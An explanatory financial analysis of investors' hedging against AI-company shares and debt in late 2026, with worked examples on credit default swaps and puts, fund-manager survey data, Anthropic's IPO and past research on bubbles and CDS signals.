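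Some investors may have moved out of AI shares in early December 2026. The Dow Jones, an index of 30 large American companies, rose 0.63% to 51,257 points, its seventh daily gain in a row, while the Nasdaq 100, which contains more technology companies, fell. *Wall Street Schluss* (2026), a German market report, described this as a flight from AI shares into defensive ones. A year earlier, Sameer Bhasin of Value Point Capital had told Bloomberg that he expected a rotation from some kinds of shares to others, and that the market probably wouldn't crash as it did in 2000.

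The selloff on 30 October looked similar. The S&P 500 fell 1.8%, but its technology stocks fell 4.2%. If technology made up a third of the index, the other two-thirds fell by only about 0.6%. Investors marked down technology much more than the economy as a whole.

Prices like these are only indirect evidence that money has moved. Every share or bond sold has a buyer. If GQG sells $1 billion of Nvidia shares to a pension fund, the risk of losing money on those shares in a crash passes to the pension fund.

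#### Bonds, cash and missed gains

Government bonds and cash are safer than defensive shares, which can also fall in a crash. A pension fund that moved $10 million from AI shares into ten-year Treasuries in early December could earn about $500,000 a year. If the AI shares then rose 20%, the fund would miss a $2 million gain.

Treasuries also carry a risk when interest rates are rising. If the yield on ten-year bonds rose from 5% to 6%, the fund's bonds would lose about 7% of their market value. The fund would still get all its money back if it held them to maturity, but it might need to sell some earlier to pay pensions. Cash or bonds that mature within a few months avoid most of that loss, though the interest on them drops quickly if the central bank cuts rates.

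Missed gains are especially serious for professional fund managers because clients compare them with an index. Suppose AI companies make up 35% of the index and rise 20% in a year while everything else stays flat, so the index gains 7%. A manager who owned only the other shares gains nothing, and some clients will leave. A manager who kept the AI shares and spent 2% of the fund on puts would gain 5%, which is much easier to explain. So even managers who think AI shares are too expensive may prefer to keep them and pay for protection.

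## Have the hedges paid off so far?

Most investors who had bought protection by mid-October 2026 could have sold it at a profit on 4 December, because AI shares had since fallen and default insurance on AI companies had become more expensive. Some investors who bought later, or who chose the wrong kind of protection, lost money even though AI shares kept falling.

### Share prices from October to December

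The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite, which has a larger share of technology companies, both closed at record highs on 6 October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). The table compares those highs with the closing levels on 23 October, when Jacobin published its article (from The Straits Times' *Wall Street closes lower to end rocky week*, 2026), and on 4 December (from Xinhua).

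| Index | 6 October | 23 October | 4 December | Change since 6 October | Change since 23 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 7,819 | 7,624 | 7,297 | −6.7% | −4.3% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 27,600 | 25,955 | 24,187 | −12.4% | −6.8% |
| Dow Jones | 51,521 | 52,215 | 50,761 | −1.5% | −2.8% |

The Nasdaq fell 4.5% in the week ending 16 October, while the Dow rose 0.7%, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026). Almost half of the Nasdaq's fall came before Marcetic's article. CoreWeave's shares lost 25.2% that week, as EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 0.4% as Nasdaq Climbs After AI Selloff* (2026) reported. They lost 15.4% on 14 October and closed at $65.81, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Every bottom-five stock fell double digits on October 14* (2026).

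The selloff on 30 October cut more than $1 trillion from the value of technology companies after Microsoft and Alphabet gave surprise signals about their spending. According to Moadel (2026), in *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%*, traders wondered who would pay for AI computing if its biggest buyers pulled back. CoreWeave closed at $55.16 that day, 29% below its price before the fall on 14 October.

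CoreWeave then rose 24.7% on 11 November. The S&P 500 gained 1.3% and had nearly recovered from a selloff the week before, according to Choe (2026), in *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*.

The recovery didn't last. On 17 November Nvidia reported revenue about $7 billion above Wall Street's forecast, but its shares gave up their early gains the next day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026). On 19 November the S&P 500 fell 2%, the Dow 2.2% and the Nasdaq 2.3%. CBS News' *Stocks plunge as investors take cover amid growing uncertainty* reported that more than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 lost value and that analysts couldn't point to a single cause.

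The following week was the American market's best in more than a year, according to Troise's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). Even so, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008, according to The Korea Times' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

On 4 December Nvidia fell 7.8% after a report that it would miss a filing deadline. The day before, senators had questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that may have reached China illegally. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years after the news about OpenAI's revenue. But shares in Anthropic, which went public in November, briefly reached a record high before slipping, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). A bet against Anthropic could have lost money on a day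 when a bet against Oracle did very well.

### $10 million of protection on Oracle

An investor who insured $10 million of Oracle's debt on 15 October paid 288 basis points, or $288,000 a year. Four days later, a new buyer had to pay 322 basis points, so the first investor was paying $34,000 a year less than the market price.

That saving was worth roughly $130,000 as a single payment, or about four times the yearly amount.

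By 4 December the spread was about 385 basis points, and the saving had grown to $97,000 a year. The table shows what investors would have made by selling their protection that day, before dealing costs. It uses a multiple of 3.85 instead of four because the higher spread implies a greater chance of default.

| Bought on | Spread paid (basis points) | Increase in value | Premiums paid | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
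| 15 October | 288 | $370,000 | $40,000 | $330,000 |
| 19 October | 322 | $240,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| 25 November | 356 | $110,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |

Even the investor who bought at a record price in late November made money, because the price rose to another record nine days later. But people who had bought much earlier gained the most. Someone who paid 50 basis points in 2025, as Altana did, and kept the contract would have gained around $1 million, assuming protection for the remaining four years cost about the same per year as a new five-year contract.

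A hedge fund that owned no Oracle bonds could keep the $330,000 as profit. A pension fund that owned $10 million of five-year Oracle bonds would also have lost money on the bonds. If their yield rose by the same 97 basis points, their price fell by about 4%, or $400,000. The swap would have covered most of that loss, leaving the fund slightly worse off than in October.

The price of protection on other hyperscalers also rose in October, so investors could have made money from that too. Eugene Grinberg of the bond data provider Solve told the Wall Street Journal that "there were no exceptions", according to The Jerusalem Post.

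### Puts on the S&P 500

The next table covers an investor with $10 million in the S&P 500 who bought index puts that expired on 4 December. The index levels are real, but the premiums are invented.

| Bought on | Strike price | Premium | Payout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 7,819 (that day's close) | $250,000 | $667,000 | $417,000 gain |
| 6 October | 7,428 (5% lower) | $100,000 | $167,000 | $67,000 gain |
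| 23 October | 7,624 (that day's close) | $250,000 | $428,000 | $178,000 gain |
| 23 October | 7,242 (5% lower) | $100,000 | Nothing | $100,000 loss |
| 19 November | About 7,177 (that day's close) | $200,000 | Nothing | $200,000 loss |

The cheaper put from 23 October paid nothing because the index ended only 4.3% lower. On 19 November the put had been worth at least $86,000, because the index had closed about 65 points below the strike price. It was probably worth a good deal more, since the index still had two weeks to fall further. The investor could have sold it at a profit that day, but held it and lost the whole premium.

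Investors who bought puts on 19 November were reacting to one of the worst days of the autumn. The S&P 500 rose 1.7% over the next two weeks, despite the fall on 4 December.

Puts on single companies can lose their value even faster. Suppose a trader bought a CoreWeave put after the fall on 14 October, with a strike price of $65. By 30 October, with the shares at $55.16, the put was worth at least $9.84. If the shares had then fallen to, say, $50 just before the 24.7% jump on 11 November, they would have risen to about $62. The payoff from exercising the put would have shrunk from $15 to less than $3 in a day.

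### How a hedge can lose money while AI shares fall

Someone who buys a put in a panic can overpay. Suppose a share costs $100 and a nervous investor pays $8 for a three-month put with a strike price of $90. A month later the share has slipped to $97, but the market is calmer and the put sells for only $4. The investor has lost half the premium even though the share fell, as expected.

#### Waiting for the fall

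Default insurance also becomes expensive if spreads don't rise for a while. At October's spread of 1,090 basis points, $10 million of protection on CoreWeave cost about $3,000 a day. The spread had to rise by about 30 basis points a month just to cover the premiums, compared with about six for Oracle. CoreWeave's spread rose much faster, to 1,314 basis points by 25 November. By then the protection had gained about $620,000 in value, and the buyer had paid roughly $120,000 in premiums. If the spread had stayed at 1,090, the buyer would have lost the $120,000.

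People who started hedging in January had to wait much longer. The S&P 500 was still 6.6% higher on 4 December than at the end of 2025, and the Nasdaq was 4.1% higher. An investor who bought a new put every three months would have spent most of the year paying for protection while the market rose. Even a three-month put bought at the October peak wouldn't have been worth exercising by 4 December if its strike price was 10% below the index, because the S&P 500 hadn't fallen that far.

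#### Hedging with the wrong index

AI shares often fell on days when most other shares rose. On 22 October the Nasdaq lost 2.6%, but most American shares gained and the Dow finished slightly higher, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). On the afternoon of 4 December CoreWeave was down 11.8% and the S&P 500 was down 1.4%, while most shares were again rising.

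This matters to an investor who mainly owns technology shares but buys puts on a broader index. A $10 million holding that tracked the Nasdaq lost $681,000 between 23 October and 4 December. The S&P 500 put with a strike price of 7,624 made $178,000 after its premium, which covered only about a quarter of the loss.

A put on the Dow would have done worse. With a strike price at the Dow's 6 October level, it would have paid $148,000 on $10 million. If it cost $250,000, the investor would have lost about $100,000 on the hedge while the Nasdaq fell by more than 12%. An index put works much better on a day like 19 November, when nearly everything falls.

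Shares and debt can also react differently to the same news. If Microsoft cuts its spending on data centres, CoreWeave may lose customers and Nvidia may sell fewer chips. But Microsoft will have more cash to repay its lenders, so protection on its debt could become less valuable. An investor who bought that protection to hedge Nvidia's shares would then lose on both.

#### Selling instead

An investor who sold $10 million of Nasdaq-tracking shares on 23 October avoided the whole $681,000 loss. They could also have earned about $45,000 in interest on the cash by 4 December, at rates of just under 4%. Tax on the sale might have offset some or all of that advantage.

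Someone who sold at the end of 2025 had missed a Nasdaq gain of nearly 19% by 6 October. Two months later most of that gain had disappeared, and the Nasdaq had done only slightly better than cash over the year, so the decision to sell looked much more sensible than it had in October.

### Prices have fallen, but borrowers are still paying

No major AI borrower appears to have defaulted by 4 December. None of the companies whose spreads jumped in mid-October had defaulted then, and *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, mentions no default in its account of the December selloff. A missed payment by Oracle or CoreWeave would have been the main news that day.

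CoreWeave had to repay $4.41 billion of debt in the second half of 2026 and another $6.18 billion in 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Wall Street steadies following jarring drops for AI stocks worldwide* (2026). It had more than $5.5 billion in cash at the end of June, enough for the 2026 repayments but not for its new data centres as well. Investors who expect CoreWeave to default eventually could still pay premiums on their hedges for years before it does.

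Until a borrower defaults, gains on default insurance can disappear. If Oracle's spread went back to 288 basis points, the investor who bought on 15 October would lose the $370,000 increase in value and would still have paid the premiums. They could keep the gain by selling now, but then they would have no protection if Oracle's finances got worse.

The falls in share prices were also much too small to count as a collapse of the whole market. Even after dropping 12.4%, the Nasdaq was above its level at the start of the year. CoreWeave's shares fell much further in the autumn, but a company's shares can lose much of their value while it keeps paying its lenders in full.

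## Does hedging show that investors expect a collapse?

Many of the hedges had made money by early December, but a profitable trade doesn't reveal what its buyer believed. The photo caption in Jacobin treats the hedging itself as proof that AI companies' business models and projections don't add up. To get from the trades to that conclusion, a reader has to accept four claims:

1. Investors are paying more for protection against failures at AI companies.
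2. They are paying more because they think failures have become more likely.
3. They have money at stake, so they are probably right.
4. The finances of AI companies therefore don't add up.

### The case for the inference

An investor who insured $10 million of CoreWeave's debt in October paid $1.82 million upfront and owed another $500,000 a year. Anyone who spends that much has a good reason to study the company's accounts first, while a columnist who wrongly predicts a crash loses very little. Large lenders also often see documents that the public doesn't, such as a borrower's contracts with its customers.

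Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle have different businesses and very different debts, yet the cost of insuring all five companies' debt rose over the same month. If only Oracle's had risen, its own borrowing would have been the obvious explanation. Eugene Grinberg of Solve said the lack of exceptions suggested broad concern about the sector rather than trouble at individual companies, The Jerusalem Post reports.

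This is decent evidence that many investors saw more risk than before. But what they need to predict correctly depends on how long they hold the trade. Someone who insured $10 million of Oracle's debt on 25 November could have sold the protection nine days later for a profit of about $100,000. That buyer only had to guess what other traders would pay in December, not how much rent a data centre will earn in 2030. A bondholder who plans to keep the contract for five years has to think much harder about 2030, but both kinds of buyer affect the same market price.

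### Hedging while expecting a gain

An investor who buys protection can keep the asset, and usually keeps it because they expect it to make money. In a hypothetical example, an investor owns $10 million of AI shares and thinks they have a 90% chance of rising 20% over the next year and a 10% chance of falling 60%. For $600,000, the investor can buy puts that cover any loss beyond the first 20%.

| What happens | Chance | Result without puts | Result with puts |
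|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares rise 20% | 90% | $2.0 million gain | $1.4 million gain |
| AI shares fall 60% | 10% | $6.0 million loss | $2.6 million loss |
| Average | | $1.2 million gain | $1.0 million gain |

The puts pay $4 million one year in ten, an average of $400,000 a year, which is $200,000 less than they cost. They can still be worth buying. If the investor borrowed $5 million to buy the shares, a 60% fall would leave them with $4 million of shares and a debt they couldn't repay. With the puts, they would have $7.4 million.

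Even an investor with no debt might do better with the puts in the long run. Suppose the investor reinvests everything for ten years, and the shares crash in one of them. The $10 million grows to about $20.6 million without puts and about $24.1 million with puts bought every year at the same relative price, because the investor keeps much more money in the crash and can reinvest it in the good years.

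In this example, an investor who put the chance of a crash above 35% would expect to lose money even on insured shares, so it would make more sense to sell. People who hedge their shares and keep them are therefore probably worried, but most of them can't see a crash as the most likely outcome. The exceptions are owners who want to sell but can't, or who would owe a lot of tax if they did.

In January 2026, Helen Jewell of BlackRock told the Financial Times that "we don't believe that we are in a bubble," but that investors should prepare for a bumpy ride that year, as Tangermann relayed. An investor who agreed with both points might well have bought puts.

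Hedging increased in 2026, but it could have done so without investors becoming more fearful, because they had more to protect. If the shares in the example had been worth $5 million a year earlier, the same investor with the same 10% fear would now want twice as much protection. Lenders also had more to insure, since AI borrowing had more than quadrupled in a year. This explains why investors bought more protection, but it doesn't by itself explain why they paid a higher price for it.

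### Banks that have lent too much

Banks buy protection to stay within their lending limits, whatever they think of AI, but this explanation becomes less convincing as protection gets more expensive. Suppose a bank lends Oracle $500 million at 2.5 percentage points above its own borrowing cost. This hypothetical margin earns it $12.5 million a year. In February 2026, insuring the whole loan would have cost about $8 million a year, leaving the bank about $4.5 million. At the price on 19 October, the insurance would have cost about $16 million a year, and the bank would have lost money. A bank that hadn't yet made the loan would have charged more interest or lent less.

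Banks that had already promised the money didn't have that choice. Sales of data-centre loans were slowing, and a bank left holding more of a loan than its limit allows may buy protection at almost any price. Some of the demand in October could therefore have come from banks whose opinion of AI hadn't changed.

It is less clear why the loans had become so hard to sell. Buyers may already have owned enough data-centre debt, or they may have grown more afraid of losing money on it. HSBC's sale of its Stargate loan at 85 cents on the dollar suggests that fear was part of the reason.

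### The people who sell protection

Every contract also has a seller, whom Marcetic's caption leaves out. When an investor bought $10 million of protection on Oracle on 19 October, someone else agreed to cover the loss in return for $322,000 a year. If Oracle defaults and its bondholders recover 40%, that seller loses $6 million. Sellers who keep the risk can lose far more than the buyers, and they are acting as if Oracle will probably pay its debts.

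The amount of trading is poor evidence that investors expect a collapse, because every trade has a seller as well as a buyer. Swap trading on big AI companies more than quadrupled between July and September, but sales rose exactly as much as purchases.

The argument that sellers of protection are optimistic accounts less well for the rise in prices. In 2025 a seller was willing to insure Oracle's debt for 50 basis points a year. By October 2026 sellers wanted more than six times as much, so they had probably become more worried too. Some sellers also aren't optimists, since a hedge fund can sell protection on Oracle for the income and bet against Oracle's shares to offset possible losses.

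#### Higher prices without more fear

Protection can become more expensive even if nobody thinks default has become more likely. Suppose three funds sell protection on a company, and each will insure up to $100 million of its debt. The funds want at least 200, 260 and 320 basis points. Buyers who need $150 million of protection can get it for 260. A bank then lends the company more and needs another $100 million of protection. The two cheaper funds can insure only $50 million more, so the price rises to 320. The chance of default implied by the price also rises, even though the bank and the funds haven't changed their views of the company.

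A shortage of sellers might also explain why there were no exceptions. A few dealers handle much of the trading in swaps on all the large AI companies. If a dealer reaches its limit for technology companies as a group, it may raise its prices for Amazon, Meta and Oracle on the same day. All three increases would then result from the dealer's limit rather than from separate judgements about each company.

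There are two reasons to think that a shortage of sellers was only part of the explanation. More dealers had entered the market in 2025, which should have made protection cheaper. AI companies' bonds and shares also fell, even though investors can trade those without a seller of protection.

### What fund managers told Bank of America

Bank of America surveys fund managers every month about what they own and what worries them. The September 2026 survey covered 190 investors who managed $512 billion, according to JRJ's *美银9月全球基金经理调查* (2026), a Chinese news report. JRJ reported that the October survey covered 161 investors who managed $453 billion and ran from 2 to 8 October. They therefore answered close to the market's peak, about a week before AI shares fell sharply.

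The table shows how the answers changed. Managers are overweight in technology if they hold more of it than the index they are measured against. The net figure is the share of managers who hold more than the index minus the share who hold less, so if 50% hold more and 13% hold less, it is 37%. The November figures come from HedgeCo.Net's *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) and Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026), a Russian news report.

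| | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net share of managers overweight in technology | 30% | 37% | 12% |
| Managers who named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk | – | 23% | 34% |
| Managers who named a disorderly rise in bond yields | 33% | 31% | 13% |
| Cash as a share of assets | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

#### October

About 45% of the managers surveyed in October expected an AI bubble in 2027, and 42% did not. Yet the group's technology holdings were the highest since August 2020. *Los gestores temen una burbuja de IA en 2027* (García Villarejo, 2026), a Spanish report on the survey, noted that managers were betting more despite their fears.

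The combination makes sense if managers thought the bubble was still to come. Prices rise in a bubble before they fall, so someone who expects one next year has a reason to own the shares now and try to sell them before the fall. The plan is risky, and people who thought a collapse was about to start wouldn't follow it. These managers were increasing their bets on technology two weeks before Marcetic's article.

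#### November

The November survey fits Marcetic's account much better. Managers made their largest cut to technology holdings since June 2006. Fifty-two percent expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, whereas in September 79% had expected no cuts in 2026. Only 16% wanted companies to spend more, the lowest share since May 2020. Asked where a credit event was most likely to start, 38% chose hyperscalers' bonds and 30% private credit.

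But these managers weren't preparing for a general crash. More of them were overweight in technology than underweight, and 3% predicted a recession. They had reduced their cash to 3.6% of assets, below the 4% to 5% that Bank of America considers neutral. The Luxembourg outlet Paperjam's *IA* noted that they were cautious about AI but hadn't retreated from risky assets. A manager who expected AI to drag down the whole market would want more cash, but one who expected only AI shares to fall could move the money into other shares.

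EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) led with the 34% figure. A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do a lot of damage, so the managers who named an AI bubble weren't necessarily predicting a crash. The survey also asked about AI spending. In November, 38% of managers, a large minority, thought companies were spending too much on AI, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

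### Bears and bulls

Steve Eisman hedged heavily in 2026 but did not bet on a collapse. In September, The Information counted him among the bears who weren't ready to bet against AI. According to Wallstreetcn, he thought the AI industry's biggest risk might be its business model. A price war or shrinking profits at the leading AI developers could lower valuations throughout the industry, but nobody knew when that would happen.

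JRJ reported that by 29 October Eisman believed AI shares were close to a tipping point. He had hedged many of his shares by borrowing more of the same shares and selling them. If an investor owns 1,000 shares and sells 1,000 borrowed ones, a gain on one position cancels the loss on the other. Eisman's portfolio as a whole was not short. He said AI was too closely tied to the rest of the market to make a decisive bet against it.

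Eisman is a good example for Marcetic because doubts about AI did motivate his hedging. But those doubts rested partly on figures that other people can check. Eisman cited an analysis in which Anthropic's revenue per dollar of equipment spending fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.70 in the third. If that analysis is right, it is an equally good reason to worry about Anthropic's finances whether or not Eisman hedged.

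Lange (2026) reported in *Steve Eisman Says "Stock Picking Is Back"* that in late November Eisman said AI was "no longer one trade" and stock picking was back. An investor who agrees can buy protection on one AI company to feel safer about owning another.

Some bearish investors did bet against AI. Michael Burry, who became famous for his trades in the 2008 crisis, had short positions in AI-related shares, and his short on Oracle was among the largest, according to Baystreet.ca's *Why The Big Short's Bet Against AI Might Not Pan Out*.

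The optimists had a mixed record. In January, Dubravko Lakos-Bujas of JPMorgan predicted another strong year for AI shares and said capital spending would probably beat expectations. Spending soared, but by 4 December the Nasdaq was up only 4.1% for the year. Banks and fund managers earn more when clients keep investing, so their forecasts deserve as much scrutiny as Marcetic's pessimism.

Many people on Wall Street were worried but did not expect a collapse. Ivan Feinseth, an analyst at Tigress Financial, worried about expensive borrowing and new regulation but expected the AI industry to cope. "I'm trying to differentiate between a concern and a catastrophe," he said in ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026). Marcetic's inference doesn't make that distinction. Investors normally hedge against concerns, and trading records can't show how many buyers had a catastrophe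 in mind.

### Anthropic's stock market debut

In November investors bought a great many shares in Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. The company priced its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, at $83 a share on the 18th, above the $70 to $78 it had expected. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*.

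Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, about 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The S&P 500 fell 2% the same day, and analysts interviewed by CBS News attributed the drop to doubts about whether markets could keep relying so heavily on AI.

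The orders reported before the sale probably overstated demand by a lot. A week before the sale, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). Orders later reached almost $500 billion. But they weren't binding, and fund managers ask for more than they want because they expect to receive only part of it, as Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*. Still, managers would have had to inflate their orders about sixfold for the real demand to fall short of $81.3 billion. The first day's trading is better evidence, because people who bought shares at $97 had to pay for them.

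Some buyers also had business reasons to invest. A group of companies including Google agreed to buy $26 billion of shares at the offer price, and Nvidia was set to buy about $10 billion. Nvidia benefits when AI developers have money to spend on chips, so its purchase is weaker evidence of Anthropic's value than a pension fund's would be.

Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Newsweek that Anthropic's valuation was "too rich", given how little anyone knew about the size of the market and how well the company could hold off competitors. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though much of that was a one-off charge.

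Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026. By the end of October, its annualised revenue was $81 billion. At the offer price, investors were paying about 18 times its annualised revenue, which will look cheap if the growth continues and very expensive if it stops.

If investors' trades could prove that AI's finances are unsound, then purchases of Anthropic's shares would prove the opposite. One investor could even have bought Anthropic shares and protection on Oracle on the same day. Those trades make sense together, because Oracle depends heavily on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. But by Marcetic's reasoning, they would lead to opposite conclusions about AI.

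### Risk and value

The first two of the four claims mostly hold up. Investors paid more for protection in late 2026. A shortage of sellers probably explains part of the increase, but the falls in bonds and shares and the November survey suggest that investors also saw more risk. They may well have been right. The last claim doesn't follow, because a company can be a risky borrower and still spend its money sensibly.

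Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for a data centre that has a 70% chance of bringing in $20 billion and a 30% chance of bringing in nothing. On average it brings in $14 billion, which is $4 billion more than it cost, but the lenders have a 30% chance of losing everything. To break even on average, they need the company to repay about $14.3 billion if the project succeeds, which still leaves $5.7 billion for the shareholders. Sensible lenders would charge a very high interest rate and buy protection against default if they could. A journalist who looked only at their trades might conclude that the project would fail.

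A company's shares can also be far overpriced while its debt is safe. Alphabet was worth $3.44 trillion in mid-November, according to Ehsan. If its shares were worth half their price, a crash could cost shareholders $1.7 trillion while Alphabet kept paying its bondholders from Google's advertising revenue. Insurance against an Alphabet default might stay cheap throughout, so an investor who watched only the price of that insurance could miss a bubble of this size.

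## Did similar signals predict earlier crashes?

Hedging could be a useful warning of a crash, though it doesn't prove that one is coming. Economists have studied what professional investors did before the dot-com crash of 2000, whether default insurance becomes expensive before bad news arrives, and how often shares crash after a very large rise. Some of these signals came before crashes, but often months too early, and some appeared when no crash followed.

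### Hedge funds in the dot-com bubble

Most hedge funds bought more technology shares in 1999, even though they had plenty of reasons to bet against them. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) used the quarterly reports that large investors must file with the American regulator to see what 53 hedge fund managers owned between 1998 and 2000. They defined technology shares as those of the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales.

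When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, these technology shares made up 31% of the managers' holdings and 21% of the whole market. The reports leave out short positions, so the economists also checked how the funds' returns moved with technology shares. The funds had shorted mainly to reduce their exposure to the overall market, and they still stood to lose if technology shares fell.

The managers shifted away from technology before the crash, but only slightly. Their technology holdings were highest relative to the market in September 1999, about six months before the peak. They did better with individual shares, owning on average 0.54% of a technology company one quarter before its share price peaked and 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter. Their technology shares beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, which suggests that they knew prices were too high and planned to get out in time.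 With only 12 quarters of data, some of this outperformance could have been luck.

The managers of these funds cut their technology holdings in early 1999, and Stanley Druckenmiller of Soros Fund Management later said the firm had predicted the end of the bubble too early. The managers then raised technology from 16% to 29% of their holdings in a single quarter, just before those shares almost doubled. The early 1999 cut was a false alarm, which is a reason for caution about the large cut that fund managers reported to Bank of America in November 2026.

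Julian Robertson's Tiger Management sold nearly all its technology shares in 1999. As other funds made large gains, clients withdrew about a quarter of the money in one of Tiger's main funds in the last three months of that year. In March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked, Robertson announced that the fund would close.

Other professionals seem to have been caught up in the excitement. Greenwood and Nagel, in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, found that younger mutual fund managers held more technology shares around the peak than their older colleagues, and that they bought more as prices rose. So it matters a great deal which professionals are buying or selling.

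### Why investors ride a bubble

An investor who knows that shares are too expensive can still make money by holding them, as long as they sell before most other people do. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, built a mathematical model of this problem. It works like this:

1. A new technology makes share prices grow unusually fast. At first the companies' prospects justify the growth.
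2. At some point they stop justifying it, but enthusiastic investors keep buying and the price keeps rising.
3. Well-informed investors notice the problem one after another. None of them knows whether they are among the first to notice or the last.
4. The bubble bursts when enough informed investors have sold. If that never happens, it bursts anyway once it reaches a maximum size.
5. Each informed investor therefore holds on for a while after noticing the bubble, and sells when the risk of waiting becomes too great.

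The rule for selling compares what the investor gains by waiting with what they could lose:

**sell when the chance of a crash > extra growth ÷ share of the price that a crash would wipe out**

Suppose the shares are rising 3% a month faster than cash, and a crash would wipe out 40% of their price. An investor should sell once the chance of a crash in the next month is above 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. If they think it is 5%, they should hold, even though a 5% chance every month adds up to a 46% chance of a crash within a year. If the bubble later grows so much that a crash would wipe out 60%, a 5% chance is enough reason to sell.

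The uncertainty in the third step keeps the bubble going. If all the informed investors noticed the bubble on the same day, each would try to sell just before the others, and the price would fall at once. When they notice at very different times, the bubble can continue even after they all know about it.

This could be why fund managers held so many technology shares in October 2026 even though many of them expected a bubble. The model also explains why minor news can cause a large fall. A disappointing announcement gives everybody a reason to sell on the same day, even if it contains little information about what the shares are worth.

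The model doesn't include hedging, but the same arithmetic shows what hedging might do. Suppose a put costs 1% a month and limits the loss in a crash to 10%. The investor now gains 2% a month by waiting, and should stay until the monthly chance of a crash passes 20%. Cheap protection could therefore keep informed investors in a bubble for longer, and heavy put buying might come well before the bubble ends.

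### Does default insurance move first?

Banks often know that a borrower is in trouble before shareholders do, because companies show their lenders unpublished forecasts. If banks then buy credit default swaps to protect themselves, the price of the swaps should rise before the borrower's shares fall.

In *Insider trading in credit derivatives* (2007), Acharya and Johnson looked for this pattern in 79 North American companies between January 2001 and October 2004. They removed the part of each day's change in the swap price that share prices could explain, then tested whether the rest predicted the company's share price over the next five trading days.

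Unexpected rises in credit spreads predicted share price falls only for the minority of companies whose credit later got sharply worse. If the spread on one of these companies unexpectedly rose by a tenth, say from 300 to 330 basis points, its shares fell by about 0.5% over the following days. The effect was stronger for companies that borrowed from more banks, and it appeared only with bad news. This supports the idea that banks were trading on private information.

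Investors would have struggled to profit from the effect. The economists sorted companies by whether they later got into trouble, which investors could not have known at the time. When they sorted companies by credit rating instead, which anyone could have looked up, the effect was about half as large and too weak to distinguish from chance. Even for the companies where the effect was strongest, the predictable change in a typical week was about as large as the cost of trading the shares.

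Later studies disagree about which market usually leads. *Are Credit Default Swaps a Sideshow?* (Hilscher, Pollet and Wilson, 2015) found that share prices predict swap prices but not the reverse. The data covered 783 companies from 2001 to 2007, and swap prices took up to four weeks to catch up with share prices, according to Tan's (2016) summary for the CFA Institute. But *Sideshow or center stage?* (Rubesam and Zimmermann, 2025) found that swaps affect shares more than the reverse.

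Swaps have a better record of anticipating changes in credit ratings. *When do CDS spreads lead?* (Lee, Naranjo and Velioglu, 2018) examined 3,470 changes in American companies' ratings or rating outlooks between 2001 and 2013, and found that swap prices contained information about particular companies that their shares and bonds did not. That advantage may have shrunk. *Do Credit Default Swaps Still Lead?* (Gadgil, 2024), a paper for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, found that in 2011–2013, 90% of the rise in spreads around downgrades came at least two days before the announcement. The figure was 78% after new rules made swaps more expensive to trade in 2016.

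Gadgil's percentages cover only downgrades that happened. They leave out the times when a spread rose and no downgrade followed, so an investor can't use them to work out how often a downgrade follows a rising spread. These studies also test predictions about single companies, days or weeks ahead, which is very different from predicting a crash across an industry. And they test prices, whereas the most striking figure in Marcetic's article is the growth in trading.

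Swaps on CoreWeave might contain early information because the company is risky and has many lenders. There is less reason to expect this of swaps on Alphabet or Meta. In October 2026 shares seem to have moved first. The Nasdaq peaked on the 6th, and CoreWeave's shares plunged on the 14th, the day before Oracle's spread jumped. One episode can't show which market usually leads, but this one gives little support to the idea that swap buyers predicted the fall.

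### Protection before the 2008 crisis

Default insurance on mortgage bonds gave an early warning of the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had made many subprime loans, which are mortgages to people with poor credit records, and packaged them into bonds. An index called the ABX tracked the price of default insurance on these bonds. By the end of February 2007, the part of the index that covered the riskier bonds had lost roughly a third of its value. American shares peaked about seven months later, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt more than 18 months later, in September 2008.

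Swaps on the banks themselves were much less useful. At the start of 2007, about 14 months before the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, protection on its debt cost less than 50 basis points a year. If creditors recover 40% of what they are owed in a default, that price implies at most a 4% chance of default within five years.

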